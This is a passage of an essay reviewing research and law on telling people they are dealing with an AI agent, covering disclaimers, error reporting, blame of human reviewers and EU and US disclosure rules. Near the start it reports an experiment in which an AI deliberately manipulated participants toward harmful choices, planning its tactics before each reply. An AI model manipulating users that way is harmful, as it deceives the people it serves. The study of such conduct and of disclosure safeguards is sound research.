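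The contrast with the sycophancy warnings has several possible explanations. The disclosures by Smith and colleagues interrupted the conversation and concerned particular sentences, whereas the banners were general and easy to ignore. The experiments also targeted different beliefs, and it is probably easier to give up a new opinion about investments than a flattering view of one's own behaviour. Repeated warnings about manipulation may also have made participants reluctant to admit that the AI had changed their minds.

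Smith and colleagues tested all parts of the interface together, so the tags may have added little to the first notice. Comparing the interface with a single, general warning about manipulation would settle this. There is some evidence that general information can be enough. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions before the chat roughly halved its persuasive effect.

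The tags varied from one reply to the next, so they could in principle have helped people distinguish good advice from bad. The experiment measured belief change, stated trust and intended reliance, but not whether people made this distinction. Every outcome the AI promoted was harmful, so a participant who rejected all of its advice would have done as well as one who rejected only the manipulative parts. People also rated the AI as less capable when they saw the disclosures, which suggests that at least some of the distrust was general.

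The method is also hard to use outside a laboratory. The AI planned each tactic before it wrote a reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. A company warning its customers about another company's chatbot would not have the plan. The chatbot's maker might have something like it, but would have to be willing to show users when its product was manipulating them.

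### Disclaimers and overconfidence

Disclaimers such as "may be inaccurate" are more common than either kind of warning. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine and AI, and collected 378 sets of ratings. The disclaimer appeared at the end in small print, at the end in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all.

Todkar's results do not support the paper's subtitle, *How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions*. To show that disclaimers create overconfidence, an experiment would have to compare people's confidence with and without them and check it against the accuracy of the advice. Todkar reports average trust of 3.94 out of 5 across all the paragraphs but does not report whether trust was higher with a disclaimer, and participants made no decisions. The evidence for the claim is a few written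 comments, including one from a participant who thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

Participants in the study rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinions. The rating was 3.40 out of 5 when the disclaimer was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Because participants reported being influenced by a warning they never saw, their ratings are a poor guide to whether warnings work. The differences between placements were also not statistically significant.

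A disclaimer might still raise trust in an AI by making it seem honest. Customers thought better of Leon's motives once they knew it was a chatbot, and a warning that an AI can make mistakes might have the same effect. An experiment could test this by attaching the same disclaimer to accurate and inaccurate advice and recording which advice people follow.

### Telling people about a known weakness

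More specific information about an AI's limits did little better in the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues. Before judging any cases, participants received different introductions to the system. Some saw no example predictions, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. A final group also learned that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness of the image could greatly alter a prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

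Each person then assessed 15 predictions, rating their trust in each and estimating its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with the system's actual performance. Learning about the weakness affected ratings of individual cases in some analyses but not in others, and it had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. People did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, but they had little to learn from because they never saw the correct diagnoses.

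The result may have been weak because participants could not tell from a photograph of a lesion whether a slightly brighter version would have led to a different prediction. The warning therefore gave them a reason to trust every prediction a little less, but no reason to doubt one more than another. A warning that the system often misjudges lesions partly covered by hair, for example, would have been easier to apply.

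Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 6% of the variation in trust, but about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the system's performance. The second figure may be larger partly for arithmetic reasons. If people trusted the system about equally whichever set they saw, but its accuracy differed between sets, the gap would depend heavily on the set even if nobody had noticed the difference in accuracy. The experiment measured stated trust and estimated accuracy, and participants did not have to act on any prediction.

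### What could tell a user which answer to doubt

These experiments gave people information that differed mainly in how specific it was to each of the agent's answers. An identity label and an error rate both apply to every answer, although the error rate is far more informative. Information about a known weakness applies to one kind of question, and it helps only if users can recognise that kind. Only a confidence rating for each answer can differ between two questions of the same kind.

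For example, suppose again that an agent gives 100 answers and 80 are right. Suppose also that 20 of the questions involve dates, where the agent gets only 8 right, and that it gets 72 of the other 80 right. In addition, it can mark 18 of its answers as doubtful, of which 15 really are wrong. A user with no other way to check the answers could then do the following:

| What the user knows | Best policy | Correct decisions (of 100) | Discrimination |
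|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of answers are right | Accept all | 80 | 0 |
| The agent is weak on dates | Reject answers about dates | 84 | 50 points |
| Which answers are doubtful | Reject the 18 marked answers | 92 | 71 points |

A user who knows only that the agent is artificial has to guess even its overall error rate, perhaps from what they have heard about other AI systems.

An error rate can still be valuable, because it helps people decide whether to use an agent at all. This depends on what mistakes cost. If accepting a wrong answer costs *c* times as much as rejecting a right one, a user should accept an answer only when its chance of being right is above

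*c* / (*c* + 1)

If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 50%, and an agent that is right 80% of the time is above it. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, as it might when the question is about a drug dose, the threshold is about 91%. A user who knows only the overall error rate should then reject every answer and ask a professional. Knowing about the weakness on dates doesn't change this, because the agent's other answers are right only 90% of the time. But the user can accept the answers the agent has not marked as doubtful, because 94% of them are right.

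Telling people how capable an agent is could also make some of them rely on it too much. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) report in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* that some players did this after learning that a game-playing AI was superhuman, but their evidence comes from simulated players and only 32 real ones.

Confidence ratings help only if they are informative and people use them. If a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, its tone doesn't help users judge which answers to trust. Assigning confidence ratings at random makes users' decisions worse. Steyvers and colleagues found that language models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people could when they read the models' explanations.

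It is less certain whether people would act on such a signal. Ventura and colleagues showed everyone a reliability score with each prediction, so their experiment can't show whether the score helped. They cite research in which people's trust and reliance often depended more on the accuracy they observed than on stated accuracy or confidence.

Users also need to know when their own judgement is worse than the agent's. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth accepting if the user would be right only half the time, but not if the user is an expert who would be right more often than the agent. Tsumura and Yamada describe work by Ma and colleagues that estimated how likely the human and the AI each were to be correct in each case. Using both estimates led to more appropriate trust than using the AI's confidence alone.

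Other methods target the user's behaviour. Tsumura and Yamada also describe experiments in which Okamura and Yamada prompted people to reconsider only when they showed signs of trusting a system too much or too little. This adjusted trust more effectively than continuously showing people how the system worked. According to Ventura and colleagues, people also rely less on wrong advice when they must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's and doubt the AI's answer where the two disagree.

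## What the evidence implies for oversight

A company can fix an agent's faults only if it finds out about them. Companies often learn of errors from complaints, or rely on an employee to catch them first. Disclosing that the agent is artificial could weaken both safeguards. Customers who forgive a chatbot may not report its mistakes, and people who think a machine can't be at fault may blame an employee who had no real chance to prevent the mistake.

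### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Leon has 1,000 conversations and makes an error in 50 of them. Customers notice 30 of the errors and report 6 to the energy company. The company then discloses that Leon is a chatbot. If customers become more forgiving and report half as many of the errors they notice, the company receives only 3 reports. A manager who judges Leon by complaints will think its error rate has halved, although Leon still makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 conversations.

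Disclosure could also make customers check Leon's answers more carefully and so notice more errors. The number of reports is

reports = errors × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

| Effect of disclosure | Errors noticed (of 50) | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Half as much reporting | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Half as much reporting, much more noticing | 45 | 10% | 4.5 |
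| A quarter less reporting, more noticing | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| Much more noticing only | 45 | 20% | 9 |

If customers become half as likely to report the errors they notice, noticing more errors can't make up for it, because even customers who noticed all 50 would send only 5 reports. If customers notice more and report just as readily, complaints rise by half and Leon seems to have got worse, although the number of errors is the same in every row. The company therefore can't tell from complaints alone what disclosure has done. The counts are also so small that a company that should expect 6 reports will receive 3 or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

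No experiment appears to have varied disclosure and then counted complaints or error reports. The food-delivery experiment in *When customers know it's AI* came close, but it measured authenticity, trust and satisfaction, not whether customers would complain again. Customers thought better of Leon's motives after disclosure, so they might report fewer errors, but people can forgive a chatbot and still report its mistake.

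The closest evidence compares machines with humans. In *Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Huang (2021) asked people to imagine a disastrous holiday planned by either an employee or an AI system. People were less willing to criticize the company to others after the AI's failure (4.37 out of 7, against 5.20 for the employee). But they were about as dissatisfied, and blamed the company about as much, as when the employee failed. Huang found the same reluctance to criticize after bad financial advice and a disappointing meal plan. Customers can therefore keep quiet about a failure they haven't forgiven, so a company that counted only public criticism would underestimate how unhappy they were.

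Huang's explanation is that the AI had based its choices on customers' past behaviour, so they felt connected to it and criticising it would have reflected badly on them. This explanation would not apply to Leon, which has little information about its customers. People may also be embarrassed to tell friends about a bad holiday but willing to complain to the company privately.

In the staged live encounters studied by Cai and colleagues, however, a human agent softened customers' negative evaluations after a failure, while a chatbot made them worse. Customers who think worse of the service might complain more.

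Few users give feedback, whatever effect disclosure has. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied how 372 software developers at Google used a coding assistant. The developers could rate every response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they did so for only about 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%). An automated analysis classed about 7% of the developers' messages as negative in tone. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down, there would have been fewer than one for every twelve negative messages. The 20% reporting rate in the Leon example may therefore be too high.

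### The moral crumple zone

Employees who supervise an AI are another safeguard, but they may be blamed for faults they couldn't control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started, but some of the pipes were useless because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed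 this.

The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Believing there was too much water, they turned off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor then went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that attention stayed on them when others had more control. The plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had built a control room that misled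 the operators.

Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news before anyone has investigated it. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer rather than the operators. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the software.

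Elish's cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Experiments suggest that it also happens outside famous accidents. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member is an AI, and mock jurors in a study by Nguyen and colleagues often shifted an AI's share of the fault to its user or its victim. Disclosure could have a similar effect if a company tells customers both that Leon is a chatbot and that an employee checks its work, because customers who excuse Leon could then blame the employee.

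Whether they would be right to blame that person depends on what the person could have done. Suppose the energy company names an employee, Maria, as the reviewer of Leon's conversations. If she has to check 1,000 of them in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each. She also needs more information than the transcript, which shows that Leon rejected a meter number but not that the database lacks the customer's street. Finally, she needs the authority to repair the database or take Leon offline. If she can only correct one customer's contract, the next customer from that street will have the same problem.

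Under the path model of blame, naming Maria as the reviewer gives her an obligation to prevent errors, but she lacks the capacity to prevent them without enough time, information and authority.

Formal rules can hide this problem. According to Elish, aviation regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research has found that people handle such sudden handovers badly, and that their attention and skills decline when automation does most of the work. But since the autopilot has met its standard, an accident after the handover looks like the pilot's failure. A company could likewise say that Leon worked properly because it passed the conversation to Maria.

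### Reviewers who disagree with the AI

Even a reviewer with enough time, information and authority may hesitate to overrule an AI if the decision could be used against them later. Research on doctors gives some idea of how large this risk is.

In an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a patient with bleeding in the brain. The radiologist missed the bleed in every version, but jurors learned different things about the AI:

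| What jurors learned | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist much more than its agreement helped, which was only slightly. Telling jurors only that the hospital had used AI would therefore not have determined how they judged the radiologist, because their judgment depended on what the AI had found.

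Some of the extra blame may be fair, because a correct warning gives the radiologist a better chance of preventing the harm. But unlike the jurors, the radiologist didn't know that the warning was correct, only that it came from a system that sometimes raises false alarms. Bernstein suspects that people think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and says that learning its error rates made them more sympathetic to radiologists who disagreed with it.

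Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a similar pattern with advice about treatment. In their story, a cancer patient came to harm after a doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. The 1,202 US participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7:

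| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, the decision seemed 0.42 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose added 0.29 points. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice therefore seemed slightly less reasonable than one who followed the AI and gave a nonstandard dose, but the difference was not statistically significant.

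German courts rely on doctors as experts in such cases. Among 248 German doctors, the AI's support raised the rating of the nonstandard dose from 5.31 to about 6.07. Its effect on the standard dose was smaller and not statistically significant. Among German lay people, by contrast, the effect was significant only for the standard dose.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI, but the same results suggest that liability could discourage them from overruling it. If disagreeing with the AI is risky, reviewers have a reason to accept its answers even when they are wrong. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists then order unnecessary tests, which cost money and worry patients.

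Penn State also describes a follow-up experiment in which all 282 participants read that an AI had flagged a scan and that the radiologist had wrongly found no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result.

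Looking twice may also improve the review, because people rely less on wrong advice when they commit to their own answer before seeing the advice. The experiment didn't test this, since the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. It did show that people give credit for a second look even when it doesn't help the patient. A company could exploit this by adding a review step that looks careful but catches few errors.

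### What companies gain by announcing supervision

After an embarrassing failure, companies often promise to supervise their systems more closely. When Facebook's algorithms caused a scandal over anti-Semitic advertising in 2017, its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised "more human review and oversight". Srinivasan and Abi tested whether such promises help a company's reputation. They told 368 people about the Fiat Chrysler recall, blamed either an algorithm or employees, and said the company would increase either managerial or technological supervision. Participants then rated the brand.

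| Supervision announced | Rating after an algorithm's error | Rating after employees' error |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | 4.71 | 4.15 |
| Human | 4.13 | 4.63 |

After the algorithm's error, people thought better of the company if it promised technological supervision than if it promised human supervision (p = 0.020). After the employees' error, they preferred human supervision, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.050).

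Every group in the experiment heard a promise of supervision, so the results can't show whether promising technological supervision improved people's opinions or promising human supervision damaged them. The researchers' earlier experiment on the same recall, which mentioned no promise, offers a rough comparison. Its ratings (4.59 and 4.17) are close to those after a promise of technological supervision, which suggests that this promise made little difference. The promise of human supervision seems to have lowered the rating by about half a point after the algorithm's error and raised it by about as much after the employees' error. This interpretation is tentative because the two experiments used different participants.

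Perhaps promising more managerial supervision reminds people that managers should already have been watching the algorithm. People may also think a software fault needs a software repair. They don't object to human involvement in general, since customers with serious complaints forgave more readily when a human replied.

Srinivasan and Abi advise companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error, even though they say it "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm". A company that follows this advice can still employ reviewers, but customers may not learn that someone could correct a decision. The results also give companies a reason to promise whatever repair sounds suitable, whether or not it works. The evidence comes from one experiment about a car defect, in which people gave their opinions immediately. Customers who saw the promised technology fail again might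 react differently.

### Practical checks

Complaints are a poor guide to how often an agent errs, so companies should also check a random sample of all conversations. If Leon makes errors in 5% of its conversations, a random check of 400 would find about 20 with errors and estimate the rate to within roughly two percentage points. Auditors would need access to the meter database, because some errors don't show in a transcript.

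The company could then compare the audit with its complaints. In the original Leon example, it would learn that only 6 of 50 errors, or 12%, had led to a report. To measure the effect of disclosure, it could tell a random half of its customers that the agent is artificial, where the law allows, and compare the share of errors reported in each half. The evidence from Google's developers supports the view that explicit feedback is too sparse to rely on, but the claim that disclosure makes the problem worse is an inference.

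An automated search for angry messages can help auditors find faults but can't replace a random sample. When Nam and colleagues checked their method by hand, 85% of the negative labels matched human judgement. But they point out that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong. Customers may also write more rudely once they know they are talking to a machine, so a change in tone after disclosure needn't mean the service has changed.

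Customers should also be able to report an error where it happens. *Feedback by Design* (2026), based on interviews with 16 users of conversational agents, found that inexperienced users often gave up on a failed conversation because they did not know they could give feedback. One said of ChatGPT, "It never asked me to". An agent could therefore ask whether it had solved the problem, which is a reasonable inference from a few interviews but has not been tested. A feedback button alone may achieve little, since Google's developers had one beside every response and rarely used it. Nam and colleagues think that users have too little motivation to interrupt their work. People might report more errors if they got something in return, such as a corrected answer or a conversation with an employee, but this too is untested.

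Finally, the company should name someone who is accountable for the agent's errors and has the power to repair it or switch it off. At the energy company, the executive who decided to use Leon would be accountable, rather than Maria. Elish's cases and the experiments on shared fault support the concern that blame will otherwise fall on whoever was closest to the error. Nobody appears to have tested whether naming an executive in advance would prevent this.

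The company should still hold Maria responsible for errors she could have caught. To judge that fairly, it needs a record of what Leon told her, what else she could see, how long she had and how often Leon's warnings are false. The radiology experiments support including the error rates, which changed how harshly jurors judged the doctor. The case for including the other items is an inference from what a reviewer needs to prevent an error.

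## What disclosure laws require, set against the evidence

The law may require the energy company to disclose that Leon is a chatbot. European law has required such notices since August 2026. Most of the newer American laws apply to companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, and exempt customer service.

### The European rule

Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. Providers need not give notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or if the law authorises the system for detecting or prosecuting crime. A police chatbot that takes crime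 reports from the public must still identify itself.

This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment to the AI Act that came into force on July 27 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the amendment itself, replaced only the paragraph of Article 50 about codes of practice. Providers of older generative systems had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but that grace period did not cover the chatbot notice, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

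The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the details. In most cases, one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough. Riskier uses, such as companions, health and financial advice, and complaints handling, probably need periodic reminders as well. A chatbot must also disclose that it is artificial whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. Leon might therefore have to give a notice at the start, periodically remind a customer who has a complaint, and answer honestly when asked "Are you a real person?"

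The duty doesn't apply if an employee properly reviews the AI's drafts and sends them as the customer's main contact. If Maria did this for every reply Leon wrote, this rule wouldn't require the company to mention Leon. Customers would see only Maria's name on a mistaken reply, which could make them even more likely to blame her.

### American laws on bots and companions

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. As enacted, it bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the conversation in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. It does not require every bot to identify itself, but anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability under the law. Leon was not trying to sell anything, so the company probably did not have to disclose that Leon was artificial. The law covers only online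 communication, so it also appears to exclude telephone sales calls like those Luo and colleagues studied.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human, but they must always tell users they know to be minors, and repeat the notice at least every three hours. Legislators had considered requiring an opening notice and three-hourly reminders for everyone, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft.

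California has since replaced the rules for minors. Under Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must tell them in suitable language that they are dealing with an AI, and repeat this periodically in long conversations. Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1. The old notice for minors ends in January and the new one begins in July, so unless another law fills the gap, operators in California will owe children only the general notice for six months. That notice is required only if a reasonable person would be misled.

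New York's rule, in force since November 2025, leaves less to the operator's judgement. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell users of an AI companion that they are not communicating with a human. They must do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. The section makes no exception for users who already know.

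*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion bot laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require operators to disclose clearly that the user is communicating with an AI. Some require this only at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices, and several are stricter for minors. Washington's law goes furthest because it also requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human.

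| Law | In effect | When a notice is due | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2, 2026 | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Covered |
| California bot law | July 1, 2019 | When a bot would otherwise deceive people for a sale or a vote | Covered only in such cases |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors, until Adam's Law takes effect | Exempt |
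| California Adam's Law | January 1, 2027; notices from July 1 | Periodically, for children | Exempt |
| New York | November 5, 2025 | At the start, up to once a day, and every three hours | Exempt |
| Hawaii | Already in force | Clear disclosure required | No business exemption |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | During 2027 | Clear disclosure required; timing varies | Exemptions for business uses |

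More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

Most experiments on disclosure and errors tested customer service, which nearly all the companion laws exempt, and none followed people who had talked to the same companion for months. The results for Leon are therefore a better guide to the European rule than to the American ones.

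### Who needs a notice, and who sees it

The European and Californian tests differ when people are unsure what they are talking to. In Europe, the provider must give notice unless it is obvious that the system is an AI, which the European Commission limits to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". The exception doesn't apply if children or other vulnerable people may use the system and would find this less obvious. Under California's SB 243, the operator must give notice only if a reasonable person would be misled.

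The tests could lead to different results for Sara, the pizza company's chatbot. About 27% of the people who had not seen the disclosure thought Sara was human, which leaves far too much doubt for the European exception to apply. But most people were not misled, so if Sara were a companion chatbot, its operator could argue that SB 243 required no notice.

The European test will produce many notices of what people already know. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label made no practical difference where nearly everyone recognised the chatbot without it, so an unnecessary notice in a typed chat seems to do little harm.

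A notice can also comply in form but go unnoticed. The Commission's list of suitable techniques includes a greeting in which the chatbot identifies itself. Sara's greeting did this, yet most people seem to have missed it. The Commission says a notice is not clear if people can easily overlook it in normal use, so a company could copy a recommended format and still break the law.

A company can test whether its notice works by asking a sample of customers afterwards what they had been talking to. Adam's Law comes close to requiring such a test. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators that admit children must check with groups of children and parents that they can find and use the chatbot's safety features. Article 50 does not require companies to test notices on users.

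The European deadline also rules out some tactics that researchers have studied. Unless it is obvious that customers are dealing with an AI, a company misses the deadline if it waits for a failure before disclosing, as Mozafari and colleagues proposed, or if its sales agent identifies itself as artificial only after making an offer.

The rule also makes some research harder. The AI Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but the Commission notes that this doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A company therefore can't leave a random half of its European customers uninformed to see whether disclosure reduces complaints. It could still compare different notices, such as a plain one and one that names the chatbot's known weaknesses.

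### What the notices leave out

The Commission wants the chatbot notice to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. The experiments give little support for this. A notice can't show which answer is wrong, and the plain identity banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no detectable effect. A better argument for labels is that they let people learn over time which partners deserve trust, as in the partner-choice experiments by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues. But people have to deal with partners repeatedly and see the results to learn this, and a customer who moves house once in five years won't have that chance.

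The Commission also gives the notice other purposes, such as reducing deception and fraud, which don't depend on whether trust rises or falls. Someone who doesn't want to discuss a debt or an illness with a machine needs to know when they are talking to one. Hiding this takes away their choice, even if the machine gives excellent advice.

Article 50, SB 243, Adam's Law and New York's notice section don't require a chatbot to warn users after an error or tell them how often it errs. Tobey and colleagues mention no such duty in the other state laws. The nearest equivalent is a duty to disclose, on request, that the chatbot is artificial. A frustrated customer who asks whether Leon is a person must get a truthful answer, but Leon doesn't have to add that the meter database is incomplete.

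The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Those instructions go to the organisations that use the systems, not to their customers, and an ordinary customer service chatbot is not a high-risk system. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies that admit children to let outsiders report child safety incidents directly to them. None of these notice rules creates a similar channel for reporting ordinary errors.

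The European Commission's guidelines on AI agents, which can make bookings, negotiate or buy things, come closest to requiring a company to name the accountable party. Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, partly so that people know who is accountable. This goes further than Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* criticizes the guidelines for covering any agent *capable* of interacting with people, when the Act covers systems *intended* to do so. Only the Court of Justice can settle how the Act should be read.

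Naming the principal would help a customer who receives a message from an unfamiliar agent and wants to know where to complain. It would help Leon's customers less, because they already know which energy company they are dealing with, but not who inside it can repair the database. It may not prevent worse treatment of the agent, since people in the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues offered an AI about as little even when they knew it was acting for a human.

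Article 50 normally requires publishers to label AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A chatbot's provider, by contrast, must tell users they are dealing with an AI even if it accepts full responsibility for every answer.

### The case against mandatory notices

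One objection to mandatory notices is that people cooperate less with agents they know to be artificial, as the sales calls, freight calls and prisoner's dilemma games showed. If the agent is good, their reluctance can hurt the people the notice was meant to protect.

Part of this cost comes from people using the information. A driver who hangs up on learning that the caller is a machine is making a choice they wouldn't have had without disclosure. Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. If disclosing an agent costs a company most of its sales, as it did in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the company will lose business to competitors that don't disclose. A mandate removes that disadvantage, at least against competitors that obey it.

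The game experiments make a stronger case against disclosure, because players who distrusted a cooperative bot may have cost themselves money. But a law can't easily allow secrecy only for good agents. Companies would have to judge their own agents, and those with bad ones would have at least as much reason to hide that they are artificial. Secrecy would also prevent people from learning that some AI partners deserve their trust.

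People who see disclosure notices often may also start to ignore them. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and recommends fitting notices to the context. The label experiments can't show how serious the problem is, because each tested a single conversation rather than repeated exposure. Ignoring a website's banner does little harm if people already know the site uses a chatbot, but the habit could also make them miss a notice they need, such as one from a voice that sounds human. That risk is a reason to use fewer, more prominent notices rather than none.

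A mandate might also make people too trusting of agents that give no notice. Someone used to hearing honest companies identify their voice agents may assume that a caller is human if there is no notice, even though fraudsters will ignore the law. Regulators can reduce this risk by telling the public that a caller who gives no notice could still be artificial, but none of the experiments above tested whether people would believe that.

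The extra tolerance that Li and colleagues observed after early disclosure may also shrink if disclosure is mandatory, because a compulsory notice is weaker evidence of sincerity. This would hurt companies but not necessarily customers, who might then be more willing to complain.

### Reminders to lonely users

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Many users know that their AI companion isn't human, and some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them. Reminders may therefore do nothing to loosen their attachment, although legislators seem to assume that users become attached because they forget the companion isn't human. A reminder could also make an isolated person in distress lonelier, by pointing out that the one who seems to care isn't a person.

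This is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the reminders in these laws have caused such harm, because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw on research about attachment and confiding rather than a trial of mandatory reminders. Their argument also applies much less to a notice before the first conversation, when users are not yet attached. Children may need reminders more than adults do, because they may find it harder to keep in mind what a chatbot is.

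New York's schedule will often fail to reach the people it is meant for. A person who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every evening will see one notice a day and no three-hour reminder, while someone who talks for seven hours without a break will see the opening notice and at least two reminders. The reminders go to the heaviest users, who may be the most dependent on the companion but also the most likely to be hurt.

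California's Adam's Law requires operators to limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, so a three-hour reminder would never appear unless a parent changed the settings. The law instead requires notices at unspecified intervals, which lets operators choose better moments.

Because a fixed timer also ignores the conversation, a reminder could appear just after a user has mentioned suicide, when a referral to a crisis service matters far more. All twelve state laws require protocols for such referrals, but a law could also let operators postpone an identity reminder during a crisis. The European Commission favours notices that depend on the context, yet it especially recommends reminders for users who may be in emotional distress or becoming dependent, the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

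Researchers could test this by giving some adult users reminders at fixed times, others at calmer moments chosen by the operator, and the rest only at the start. They would measure loneliness, distress and time spent with the companion over several months, excluding people at immediate risk and monitoring the rest closely. Until someone runs such a study, legislators have better grounds for requiring an opening notice and honest answers than for requiring frequent reminders to adults.

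### Why a notice should not be a waiver

A company might argue that customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot accepted the risk of a wrong answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, is a useful test of this argument. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the refund.

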